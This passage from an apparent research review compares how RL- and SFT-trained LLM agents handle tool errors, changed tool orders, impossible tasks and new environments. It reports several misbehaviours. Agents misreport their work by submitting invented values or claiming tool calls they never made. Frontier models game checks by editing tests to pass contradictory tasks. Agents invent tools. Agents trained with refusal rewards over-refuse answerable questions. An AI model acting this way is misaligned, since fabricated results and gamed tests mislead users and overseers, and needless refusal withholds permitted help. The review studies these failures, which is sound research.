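They present this as a hypothesis, and it cannot be literally true of the SFT agent. To find a place's coordinates from its phone number, the agent has to copy the name returned by the first tool into the second call. It does this well and kept almost 100% of its accuracy when results arrived in a new layout. A narrower version is more plausible, in which the agent reads a result for the value it expects but rarely changes its next step because of it. This would also explain why the agents that Gu and colleagues trained by SFT repeated an old command after the environment had shown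 them the new one.

Because only the RL agent encountered failed calls in training, the experiment cannot show whether the method or the data caused the difference. A proper test would also train an SFT agent on recordings that contain failures and an RL agent in an environment where calls never fail. The hypothesis also predicts that an RL agent should respond better to any unusual result, but it handled empty results hardly better than the SFT agent did.

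### Recovery after RL in other environments

If RL teaches agents to respond to errors, its benefits should be greatest just after something goes wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested this by comparing a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO. They put both versions in identical situations, then sampled and scored 16 actions from each. One environment was FrozenLake, a grid game where they could calculate the exact value of every move. The other was a programming task, where they scored code by the share of tests it passed.

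In ordinary situations, the RL model chose the better action only 42.8% of the time in the game and 46.8% in programming. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. From the same error states, the RL model completed the game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. In programming, the RL model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

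But recovering takes extra turns. With a quarter of the usual turns, the RL model did no better than the base model on any of four benchmarks. RL may therefore help little when a developer tightly limits calls or the agent takes actions it cannot undo. These errors were also the agent's own bad moves, not tool failures.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* that agents trained with ordinary GRPO still recover poorly from failed tool calls. In one file-handling task, their 8-billion-parameter base model kept repeating invalid calls until the conversation broke down. After GRPO, the model identified the error but used a parameter that the command did not have. They argue that a low reward discourages a failed call without showing the agent what to do instead.

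Their alternative takes one of the agent's failed calls, adds an error message written by another model, and samples several new attempts from that point. GRPO then compares these attempts, which gives the agent concentrated practice at recovering. On a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark, this raised the share of tasks the agent completed after at least one error by an average of 5.7 points over ordinary GRPO. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. When every error was followed by the same generic message, accuracy reached only 44.0%, so informative error messages help during training as well as in use.

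When a tool fails, an agent also has to work out whether to retry it, switch to an equivalent one, or stop because nothing will work. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, designed separate scenarios for each of these responses. They injected faults into 40% of the calls that could otherwise succeed, up to a limit per task. Some faults were explicit errors and others were silent corruptions, such as out-of-date values. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by up to 46.7 points. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell by roughly 30% across 21 models when the first call returned a temporary error and the agent had to try again.

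In Bench2Robust, RL on tasks with injected faults raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success under faults from 20.1% to 26.4% on unseen shopping tasks. Without RL, the base model reached 36.9% when its prompt included advice on which tools could replace each other and how often recovery had worked after each kind of error. Combining RL with the advice raised success to 40.8%. The RL model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general tool-calling test. Current information about the tools therefore helped more than training the model to recover, but that information has to be collected first.

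### Recovery after SFT on recorded mistakes

SFT improves recovery when the training recordings include recoveries. The best-controlled evidence comes from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary computer programs and take over tasks after something has gone wrong. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 8,577 recordings of successful recoveries and, as a control, trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. On failures that the original model had caused, training on ordinary successes raised the model's recovery score from 19.9% to 23.6%, while training on recoveries raised it to 35.2%. The model trained on recoveries also did better on tasks that started cleanly, solving 24.5% within three tries, compared with 13.8% for the control.

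Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the base model that Lv and colleagues used and trained it on recordings of a stronger model testing its tools and correcting its own errors. Without the self-corrections, accuracy after SFT was 56.2% instead of 59.7%, and on the hardest group of tasks it was 50.8% instead of 57.4%. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) compared two sets of 1,200 recordings for training agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. Agents trained on recordings with failed attempts and recoveries had a lower rate of faulty calls and completed more tasks than agents trained on error-free recordings.

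These results suggest that SFT doesn't always produce an open-loop agent. They don't show that training on recorded recoveries works as well as RL, because none of these experiments compares the two with equal experience of failure. RL may also help after SFT. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared 100 trajectories from an agent before and after a round of RL that followed SFT, and found that RL improved error recovery, though it remained the agent's weakest ability.

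### Shortcuts and reversed order

Errors force an agent to change its plan partway through a task. An agent may also need a different plan from the start because the tools must now be combined differently. Lv and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In the first, they added a tool that combined two old ones. For example, `get_tel_by_name` finds a phone number directly from a name, where before an agent had to find the coordinates first. Three such shortcuts, tested separately, accounted for 4 to 15% of the RL agent's calls and about 1% of the SFT agent's. The base model's figures were 6 to 28%, higher than the RL agent's for two of the three shortcuts. Here too, RL preserved more of the base model's flexibility than SFT did, but did not clearly increase it.

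The SFT agent ignored the shortcuts and so made extra calls, but it kept at least 98% of its accuracy, evidently because the old tools still worked. Lv and colleagues point out that the RL agent used the fewest calls, but it had also used the fewest in the original setting, with 2.68 per task against 2.88 for the SFT agent. The RL agent's average fell to 2.55 and 2.49 with two of the shortcuts and did not fall with the third.

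The lookups between names, coordinates and phone numbers ran one way in a circle, and the second test reversed their direction. An agent that had a name and needed coordinates now had to look up the phone number first. The tool descriptions gave the new order.

Both trained agents kept only 48% of their accuracy, while the base model kept 69%. The trained agents were still about twice as accurate, at 39.7% for SFT and 43.6% for RL, compared with 20.2% for the base model. But some tasks, such as finding the district of a named place, never use the circle, so many of the remaining correct answers may not have needed a new plan.

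Lv and colleagues report that both agents often behaved as though the old order still applied. The RL agent averaged 1.81 calls per task, down from 2.68, which suggests that it often answered before completing the chain, although the reversal also makes some routes shorter. It had perfect retention when a price rule changed, but applying a new discount alters only one calculation. Reversing the lookups means rebuilding the whole chain from the descriptions.

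The two agents' equal retention depends partly on when training stopped, because the SFT agent improved sharply on this test in its last 200 steps. The RL agent's results were steadier, but between steps 40 and 280 its accuracy rose by 37 points in the original setting and by only six with the order reversed. Most of what it learned in that time helped only when the tools kept their original order, which never varied during training.

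## When the task cannot be done

In the tests with broken tools and reversed lookups, an agent could still reach the right answer. Other tasks cannot be done, for instance because a traveller forgot to name the destination or the only booking system is down. The agent should then stop and tell the user why. Forced completion is answering anyway after seeing that the task cannot be done. Lv and colleagues regard it as the characteristic failure of RL.

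### Missing details and fatal errors

Lv and colleagues made tasks in the Beijing directory impossible in two ways. In some, they removed a necessary detail from the request and had people check that the task could no longer be solved. In others, the request was complete, but the distance calculator, the coordinate search or the adult price tool returned an error, and no other tool could replace it. A separate language model judged whether the agent had refused in each conversation.

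In one transcript, the user asks for the district of a place but gives no name. The SFT agent claims to have used a tool without calling one, and gives the district as "adname", which is the directory's label for a district. The RL agent searches for a place called "?", receives the error "Record not found", and answers "Unknown". In another transcript, the user asks for the distance between two points but leaves out the latitude of the second. The RL agent uses the first point's latitude for both and reports 8,312.0 metres. The calculator worked correctly, but the distance is to a point the user never specified, and the answer does not mention the substitution.

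The RL agent gets the same fatal error that led the SFT agent to report an invented distance as a calculated one. It writes that the calculator seems to be unavailable, says it will assume a distance of about 10,000 metres, and submits 10000.0 as its final answer. A person who reads the whole reply can see that the number is an assumption, but software that reads only the answer field cannot. In a third transcript, the RL agent gets the same error and replies that it cannot calculate the distance with the available tools.

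The base model refused 12.2% of the tasks that contained a fatal error. The SFT agent refused 0.3% of them at step 200 and 0.2% at step 800. Lv and colleagues plot the RL agent's rate without printing the value, and describe both trained agents' rates as low. The base model already failed to refuse almost 88% of these tasks, so neither training method created the problem. Other models have this problem too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that on ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark, frontier models scored only 37 to 45% at recognising tasks that their tools could not solve.

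The transcripts fit Lv and colleagues' view that the RL agent notices the error and answers anyway. But the SFT agent almost never refused, and it had no reward for correct answers, so such a reward cannot be the only reason an agent always answers.

### What a guess earns and what a refusal earns

The Beijing reward is 0.8 × correct + 0.2 × well-formed. On a solvable task, a well-formed refusal earns 0.2, while a well-formed guess that is right with probability $p$ earns 0.2 + 0.8$p$ on average. Guessing therefore earns more on average than refusing if the guess has any chance of being right, and the same if it has none.

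More generally, let $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{wrong}}$ and $r_{\text{refuse}}$ be the rewards for the three outcomes. An answer earns $p\,r_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{wrong}}$ on average, which exceeds the reward for refusing when

$$p > \frac{r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

| Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
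|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

The top row shows the reward from the Beijing experiment. Adding impossible tasks to the training set would not be enough to teach refusal with that reward. If no answer counts as correct, an honest refusal and an invented distance both earn 0.2, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The scoring must also count a refusal as correct when the task is impossible, or at least score it above a wrong answer.

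*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with the reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. In the earlier group of eight attempts, with one lucky correct guess, six wrong answers and one refusal, the Beijing reward gave the refusal the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.38. Under the new reward, the mean is −0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, so the advantages are +2.33 for the correct guess, +0.90 for the refusal and −0.54 for each wrong answer. Training now makes the refusal more likely. If five of the attempts had been right and two wrong, the refusal would have an advantage of −0.44, so training would make refusal less likely on a task the agent can usually solve. The refusal's advantage changes sign when right and wrong answers are equally common, which matches the 50% threshold.

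### Refusal before and after RL

The Beijing experiment cannot show whether the reward or the lack of impossible tasks in training causes forced completion, because Lv and colleagues did not train an RL agent with impossible tasks or with a reward for refusal. Experiments on mathematics and web search come closer to separating the two causes.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used RL to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, without tools. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model from the Beijing experiment, refused 30% of one set of word problems before RL and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions. The reward explanation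 predicts this pattern, although these training problems also all had answers.

Refusals also fell in a search agent. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that another team had trained by GRPO, using a reward based on correct answers. The prompt told both models to admit when they could not solve a question. On 80 questions, refusals fell from 15 to 3, while correct answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to 36. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The paper gives the final refusal rate as 3.65%, but its other figures imply 3 out of 80, or 3.75%.) All the questions had answers, and the drop in refusals corresponds to a net gain of eight correct answers and four wrong ones. Refusing less was therefore partly an improvement, which it could not be on an impossible task.

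*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports experiments in which the search tool itself refuses to help with unanswerable questions. Search-R1, an agent whose RL reward required an exact match with the right answer, still refused in fewer than 1% of episodes and answered wrongly in 94%. The tool's refusal raised the average refusal rate of three other models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, from 24.4% to 83.7%. The rate for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better for these two, raising their rate to 17.3%. Search-R1's result is consistent with the reward explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, so the reward cannot be isolated as the cause.

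### Inventing a tool that does not exist

An agent can also respond to an impossible task by inventing the tool it needs. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test for this from 296 tools. In one version, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the prompt provides only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model fails if it makes up a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

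Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

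Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning has more to do with the rise than RL does. Their comparison shows that the same reward can produce very different amounts of invention. But the model that reasoned also learned far more of the training task, so two equally skilled models might differ less. A general decline in following instructions is unlikely to explain the rise, because the model's score on a standard test of this ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

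Failures also became more common when the researchers trained the model with RL on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. This makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to always call a tool. The effect does not require RL either. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed 74.3% of the tests with no tool, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although that training is not the only difference between the two models.

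When no tool was available, the RL model failed 90.2% of the time. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered this rate only to 87.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, lowered it to 55.8%. The better reply was honest when the tool was missing and made a correct call when it was present, but the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks still fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

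### Changing the reward, the tasks or both

Song and colleagues changed both the training problems and the reward. They replaced 10% of the problems with versions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. The model earned a reward of 1 for refusing one of these and 0 for answering it. On ordinary problems, it earned a reward only for a correct answer.

This reward makes a finer distinction than a reward of +1, 0 or −1. Suppose a problem has no answer with probability $u$, and the model solves it with probability $p$ if it has one. Refusing earns $u$ on average, and answering earns $(1-u)p$. With $p$ = 0.5, refusing earns more only if $u$ exceeds one third. The reward therefore encourages a model to look for signs that a problem is impossible, but not to admit that it cannot solve a problem that is merely hard.

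After training with this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90% to 85% on a school-level test and from 57% to 50% on competition problems, but stayed at 72% on another test. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

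All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that had begun to refuse almost every factual question would still score 99%. Some of the training signal was also wrong. The researchers checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% did not meet their standard.

Wei and colleagues give the clearest evidence on the effect of the reward. They used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions under two rewards. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including a refusal. The second differed only in giving 0 for a refusal. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, which received retrieved documents with each question.

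| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| RL, refusal scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| RL, refusal scored 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Changing one number in the reward raised refusals from almost none to more than a third. The model gave about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do, which is little for a film recommendation but can be serious for a drug dose. SFT on correct answers suppressed refusal as completely as the stricter RL reward did, so both methods can produce a model that always answers.

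Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, varied the tasks and the reward separately when training a search agent. They again used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied GRPO either directly or after SFT on 5,000 recorded searches. In some runs they mixed in unanswerable questions, where a refusal presumably counted as the correct answer. In others they kept the ordinary questions and gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward for any refusal.

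| Change to the RL stage | RL only: correct | RL only: refused | SFT then RL: correct | SFT then RL: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable questions | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% unanswerable | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% unanswerable | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |
| Refusal reward 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Refusal reward 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Refusal reward 0.2 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
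| Refusal reward 0.8 | – | – | 42.6% | 44.1% |

(A dash marks a setting without a published result.)

Training on unanswerable questions had almost no effect on the agent that began with SFT, but rewarding it for refusing had a large effect. This may be because the agent almost never refused at the start. GRPO can reinforce only what appears among the agent's own attempts, and at most 30% of the questions could reward a refusal. Without SFT, the unanswerable questions had a strong effect, but too many made the agent give up on questions it could have answered. All the test questions had answers, so these figures measure how readily the agent gives up, not how well it recognises an impossible task.

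Chen and colleagues' RL training included some customer-service tasks that were impossible because every route to a solution was blocked for the whole episode. They did not reward stopping, because that might encourage agents to stop too early. An unfinished task could earn partial credit for steps that matched the expected solution, but correctly deciding to stop earned nothing. They put advice to stop in the prompt instead. They therefore do not claim that the reward taught their agent to stop, and they tested task success only on solvable tasks.

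These experiments support part of Lv and colleagues' explanation. A reward that treats refusals as errors can suppress them, and a different reward can bring them back. The lack of refusals in the training data also matters, since SFT produces the same habit and, in the Beijing directory, recorded examples of refusal almost eliminated it. None of the experiments included the direct test, which would be to train a multi-tool agent by RL with a reward for refusal and then break its only useful tool.

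### When the score and the task come apart

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a related failure in a simpler agent, which was trained on a video game with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it pursued the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but during training the agent earned it equally well by learning to get the coin or to reach the end.

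Forced completion may have a similar origin. If every training task has an answer, a model that has learned to always submit a plausible value can behave the same as one that has learned to submit a value only if the tools support it. When the tool breaks, only the first model still submits a value. The comparison is imperfect because the base model also failed to refuse most impossible tasks, so training may have strengthened an old habit instead of creating a new goal.

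In reward exploitation, by contrast, the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks impossible by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. An honest agent would have reported the contradiction and failed the tests, but frontier models often passed, for instance by editing the tests or writing code to handle particular test cases.

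Rewarding refusal can make an agent refuse too often. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained without SFT refused 99.9% of questions when a refusal earned only 0.05. In principle, answering has the higher expected reward in that setting whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%, and the same agent reached 49.3% accuracy when refusals earned nothing. A likely cause is the way GRPO scales rewards. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group with one refusal and seven wrong answers, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, a tiny reward can therefore push the agent towards refusal as hard as a large one. Once all the attempts in a group are refusals, their advantages are zero, so training no longer pushes the agent back towards answering.

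Their remedy ties the reward for refusing to the difficulty of each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that an agent trained without refusals answers the question correctly, and then set the basic reward for refusing to

$$1 - p^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when $p$ exceeds 50%. With $\gamma$ = 0.2, the paper's preferred setting, the threshold falls to about 25%, which encourages the agent to keep trying. The method also lowers the reward whenever the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict. After SFT, it produced 52.9% correct answers and 19.2% refusals, compared with 55.2% and 1.2% when refusals received no reward. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%.

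Liu and colleagues, who built the BAPO search agent, found the same tendency in a 3-billion-parameter model. With a fixed reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know", the model gave that answer on 53.1% of questions and answered only 30.6% correctly. They first changed the training so that it gave the reward only if none of the attempts in the group was correct. This lowered refusals to 35.2% and raised accuracy to 37.8%, but the model still gave up too easily.

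They then controlled when the reward applied. Early in training, it switched on only if refusals fell below 5%. Once accuracy stopped improving, it applied more fully, except on questions where the agent's attempts still produced many different answers. With these controls, the model refused 16.8% of questions and answered 44.8% correctly, close to ordinary GRPO's 45.1%.

To check whether the refusals were sensible, the refused questions were given to an agent trained by ordinary GRPO, with five attempts at each. It failed all five attempts on about three quarters of the questions. This similar agent answered the rest at least once, so even the more careful reward trained the refusing agent to give up on some questions it could have answered.

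## When the whole environment is new

RL agents coped better than SFT agents with many changes to one part of a familiar environment. When the tasks, tools and results are all new, RL agents still do well if only the vocabulary differs. In environments that work differently, RL brings small gains in one set of experiments and losses in another.

### From place lookup to medical registration

Lv and colleagues tested their two agents in a medical version of the Beijing directory, with new requests, tools and results. For example, `search_map_coordinates` became `get_medical_facility_coords`, `caller_id_lookup` became `lookup_facility_by_hotline`, and the adult and child ticket prices became the costs of a check-up and a vaccine.

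| Agent | Accuracy, original directory | Accuracy, medical directory | Retention | Invalid calls, medical directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.3% | 26.8% | 91% | 22.5% |
| SFT, step 800 | 82.3% | 59.2% | 72% | 16.1% |
| RL, step 160 | 81.8% | 73.5% | 90% | 11.2% |
| RL, step 280 | 91.4% | 87.8% | 96% | 7.5% |

In the medical directory, the finished SFT agent gave 203 fewer correct answers than in the original directory, and the finished RL agent gave 31 fewer. RL's higher original accuracy does not explain this gap, because at step 160 the RL agent was about as accurate as the finished SFT agent in the original directory but scored 14 points higher in the medical one. The SFT agent kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the base model did, but it still answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

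Longer training did not make the agents more brittle here. The SFT agent's retention rate rose from 60% at step 200 to 72% at step 800. The RL agent's fell from 84% at step 40 to 77% at step 80, then rose to 96%.

Each of the medical directory's twelve tools does the job of one original tool, and the lookups between names, coordinates and phone numbers still run one way in a circle. In one transcript, the agent looks up a medical facility that has the same random name and coordinates as a place in the original tests. The change therefore resembles renaming all twelve tools at once and rewording the requests to match. Synonyms for a single tool had already reduced the SFT agent's accuracy by up to 8%, so a loss of 28% from twelve new names is not surprising.

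Lv and colleagues present the test as a transfer of reasoning structure to a new domain, and the RL agent did carry over the structure it had trained on. But when they kept the domain the same and reversed the lookups, both agents retained only 48% of their accuracy.

### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi and colleagues used environments that differ in much more than vocabulary. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine. In BabyAI, it moves around a grid of rooms, finding and fetching objects. The other three are WebShop, ALFWorld and TextCraft, the simulated shop, household and crafting game that Gu and colleagues also used in their renaming tests. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by GRPO in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five. The scores average eight attempts at every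 task. These are the results for the larger model, with the training environment in bold:

| RL training in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
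| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

For both model sizes, scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where the agent had trained. In held-out environments, where it had not trained, the average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Training carried over much better to harder tasks within the same environment. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

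Twenty-eight of the 40 held-out scores were higher than the base model's, but the gains were uneven. For the larger model, BabyAI tests account for about 60% of the held-out gain, and without them the average gain falls to 1.7 points. Training in other environments brought no net improvement in SearchQA or ALFWorld at either model size. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since BabyAI has only 90 test tasks and TextCraft has 100.

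Xi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to SearchQA and ALFWorld to strict checking of actions and sparse feedback. ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." This cannot be the whole explanation, because they list the same characteristics for TextCraft, where every agent trained elsewhere improved. One difference is that TextCraft has three kinds of command and ALFWorld has thirteen, so an agent new to ALFWorld has more to work out from the same uninformative replies.

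The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the larger model gained 18.5 points. Both environments involve searching. In one transcript, the base model pastes the entire shopping request into the search box, gets irrelevant results and picks an item from the wrong category. The model trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and selects the right product. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only two points, and training in SearchQA lowered the ALFWorld score by ten.

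### The harm from BabyAI

Training in BabyAI caused the largest loss, cutting the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. At every step, BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions, such as "turn left" or "pickup red ball 1", so the agent only has to choose one. The other four environments provide no such list. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and got worse at reasoning over many steps, and so could not produce the right actions in WebShop.

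Their other results fit this explanation poorly. TextCraft and ALFWorld also lack the list, yet the same agent's scores rose by 5.6 and 1.6 points, respectively. After the same training, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 on WebShop but fell from 13.2 to 4.5 on ALFWorld. If dependence on the list is the cause, it lowered the two models' scores in different environments. Training an agent in BabyAI without the list would test this explanation directly.

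Kim and colleagues found that giving agents a list of valid tools during training helped them adapt to a new interface. This is compatible with the explanation, because their agents still received a list in the new interface, while the BabyAI agent no longer had one.

### How the agents failed

To see what went wrong in unsuccessful attempts, Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort them into eight categories:

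- misreading the instructions or giving the answer in the wrong format
- guessing instead of using the tools
- issuing an action that the environment cannot carry out
- meeting a minor requirement at the expense of an essential one
- treating an answer as settled without checking it, which they call confirmation bias
- contradicting or forgetting earlier steps
- making a logical or numerical error
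- stopping too early or failing to give the command that ends the task

Confirmation bias made up more than 10% of failures in every environment, whether or not the agent had trained there. Guessing accounted for 23.8% of failures in SearchQA among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. These agents could have checked their guesses with a working search engine, unlike the Beijing agents whose only useful tool had broken.

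The difference was clearest in WebShop, where forgetting or contradicting earlier steps made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. WebShop returns long pages of products, and agents new to it seem to lose track of what they have already seen or done. In SearchQA, an agent trained in ALFWorld got stuck in a similar way, repeating nearly identical searches and getting the same results, while one trained in SearchQA refined its query and recovered.

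Xi and colleagues suggest that agents become overconfident after training. They compared agents trained in the test environment with agents trained elsewhere, so their comparison does not show whether the base model was any less confident.

### Training in several environments

Training an agent in a second environment added almost nothing, on average, to its scores in new environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in all 20 ordered pairs of environments, first in one and then in the other. In the three environments left out of each pair, their published scores average 3.8 points above the base model's, compared with a gain of 3.4 points after training in one environment.

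The results behind the average vary widely. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, the highest of any agent not trained in WebShop. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 49.7, although training in either one alone had raised it. Training in BabyAI also remained harmful in some combinations. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

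The order of the training environments also mattered. An agent that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft and 24.1 in ALFWorld. With the order reversed, the scores were 25.0 and 14.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with BabyAI helps because it gives detailed feedback, while SearchQA is stricter and less informative, so the agent moves from easier to harder conditions.

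Training an agent with RL in a second environment usually lowered its score in the first only slightly. The average loss was about two points, and the largest was nine, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. This fits the earlier evidence that RL causes little forgetting. Xi and colleagues also report that agents trained in sequence match or exceed agents trained only in the second environment. But in their detailed scores, the sequentially trained agent was ahead in 5 of 20 cases and 2.3 points behind on average.

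They then trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together, and found that the two approaches performed comparably. This result is useful to a developer who can train in every environment the agent will use. It does not show how either approach performs in unfamiliar environments, because none of the five was held out for testing.

### Losses in held-out environments

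Liu and colleagues at Meta found the losses in unfamiliar environments that gave the data view some of its support. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban) and measured its success in the others. They repeated every experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged each result over the last four saved versions of the agent.

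The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little ability there for training to damage. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models, which the table calls the RL start and the SFT start. The RL start received 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The SFT start received SFT on expert recordings from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of a model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

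| Starting model | Further RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL start | None | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0%** | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8% | **58.0%** | 12.8% | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | **48.5%** | – |
| SFT start | None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| | WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
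| | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| | SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

(Bold marks the environment of the further RL. Liu and colleagues left out SciWorld for agents from the RL start because success stayed near zero.)

Of the 18 held-out scores, 16 fell. The average loss was 9.5 points from the RL start and 4.4 from the SFT start.

Resemblance between environments did not predict which training would do the least harm. SciWorld is a laboratory simulator in which the agent opens containers, moves objects and uses equipment, much as it does in ALFWorld's simulated household. Yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score to 10.0%, while training on abstract Sokoban grids left it at 13.0%.

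### State richness and planning complexity

The amount of information to process and the length of the plans correlate better with smaller losses. Liu and colleagues call these state information richness and planning complexity. They measure richness by the average number of characters in the text describing the current situation, and complexity by the average number of steps in 128 attempts by the SFT start. They limit each attempt to 50 steps and count every failed attempt as 50.

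| Training environment | Characters per state | Average attempt length | Rank by held-out success (SFT start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

SciWorld and Sokoban have long states and long attempts. WebShop has long states but shorter attempts, because the agent mostly looks through products until one matches. ALFWorld has long attempts but short states.

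Four environments are too few to establish that either property matters, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. The measure of planning complexity is also crude. If the SFT start solved about 14% of the Sokoban puzzles, as it did in the main test, failures would contribute 43 of the 44 steps, and successful attempts would average only about seven. The measure may reflect how often the model fails more than how far ahead it has to plan.

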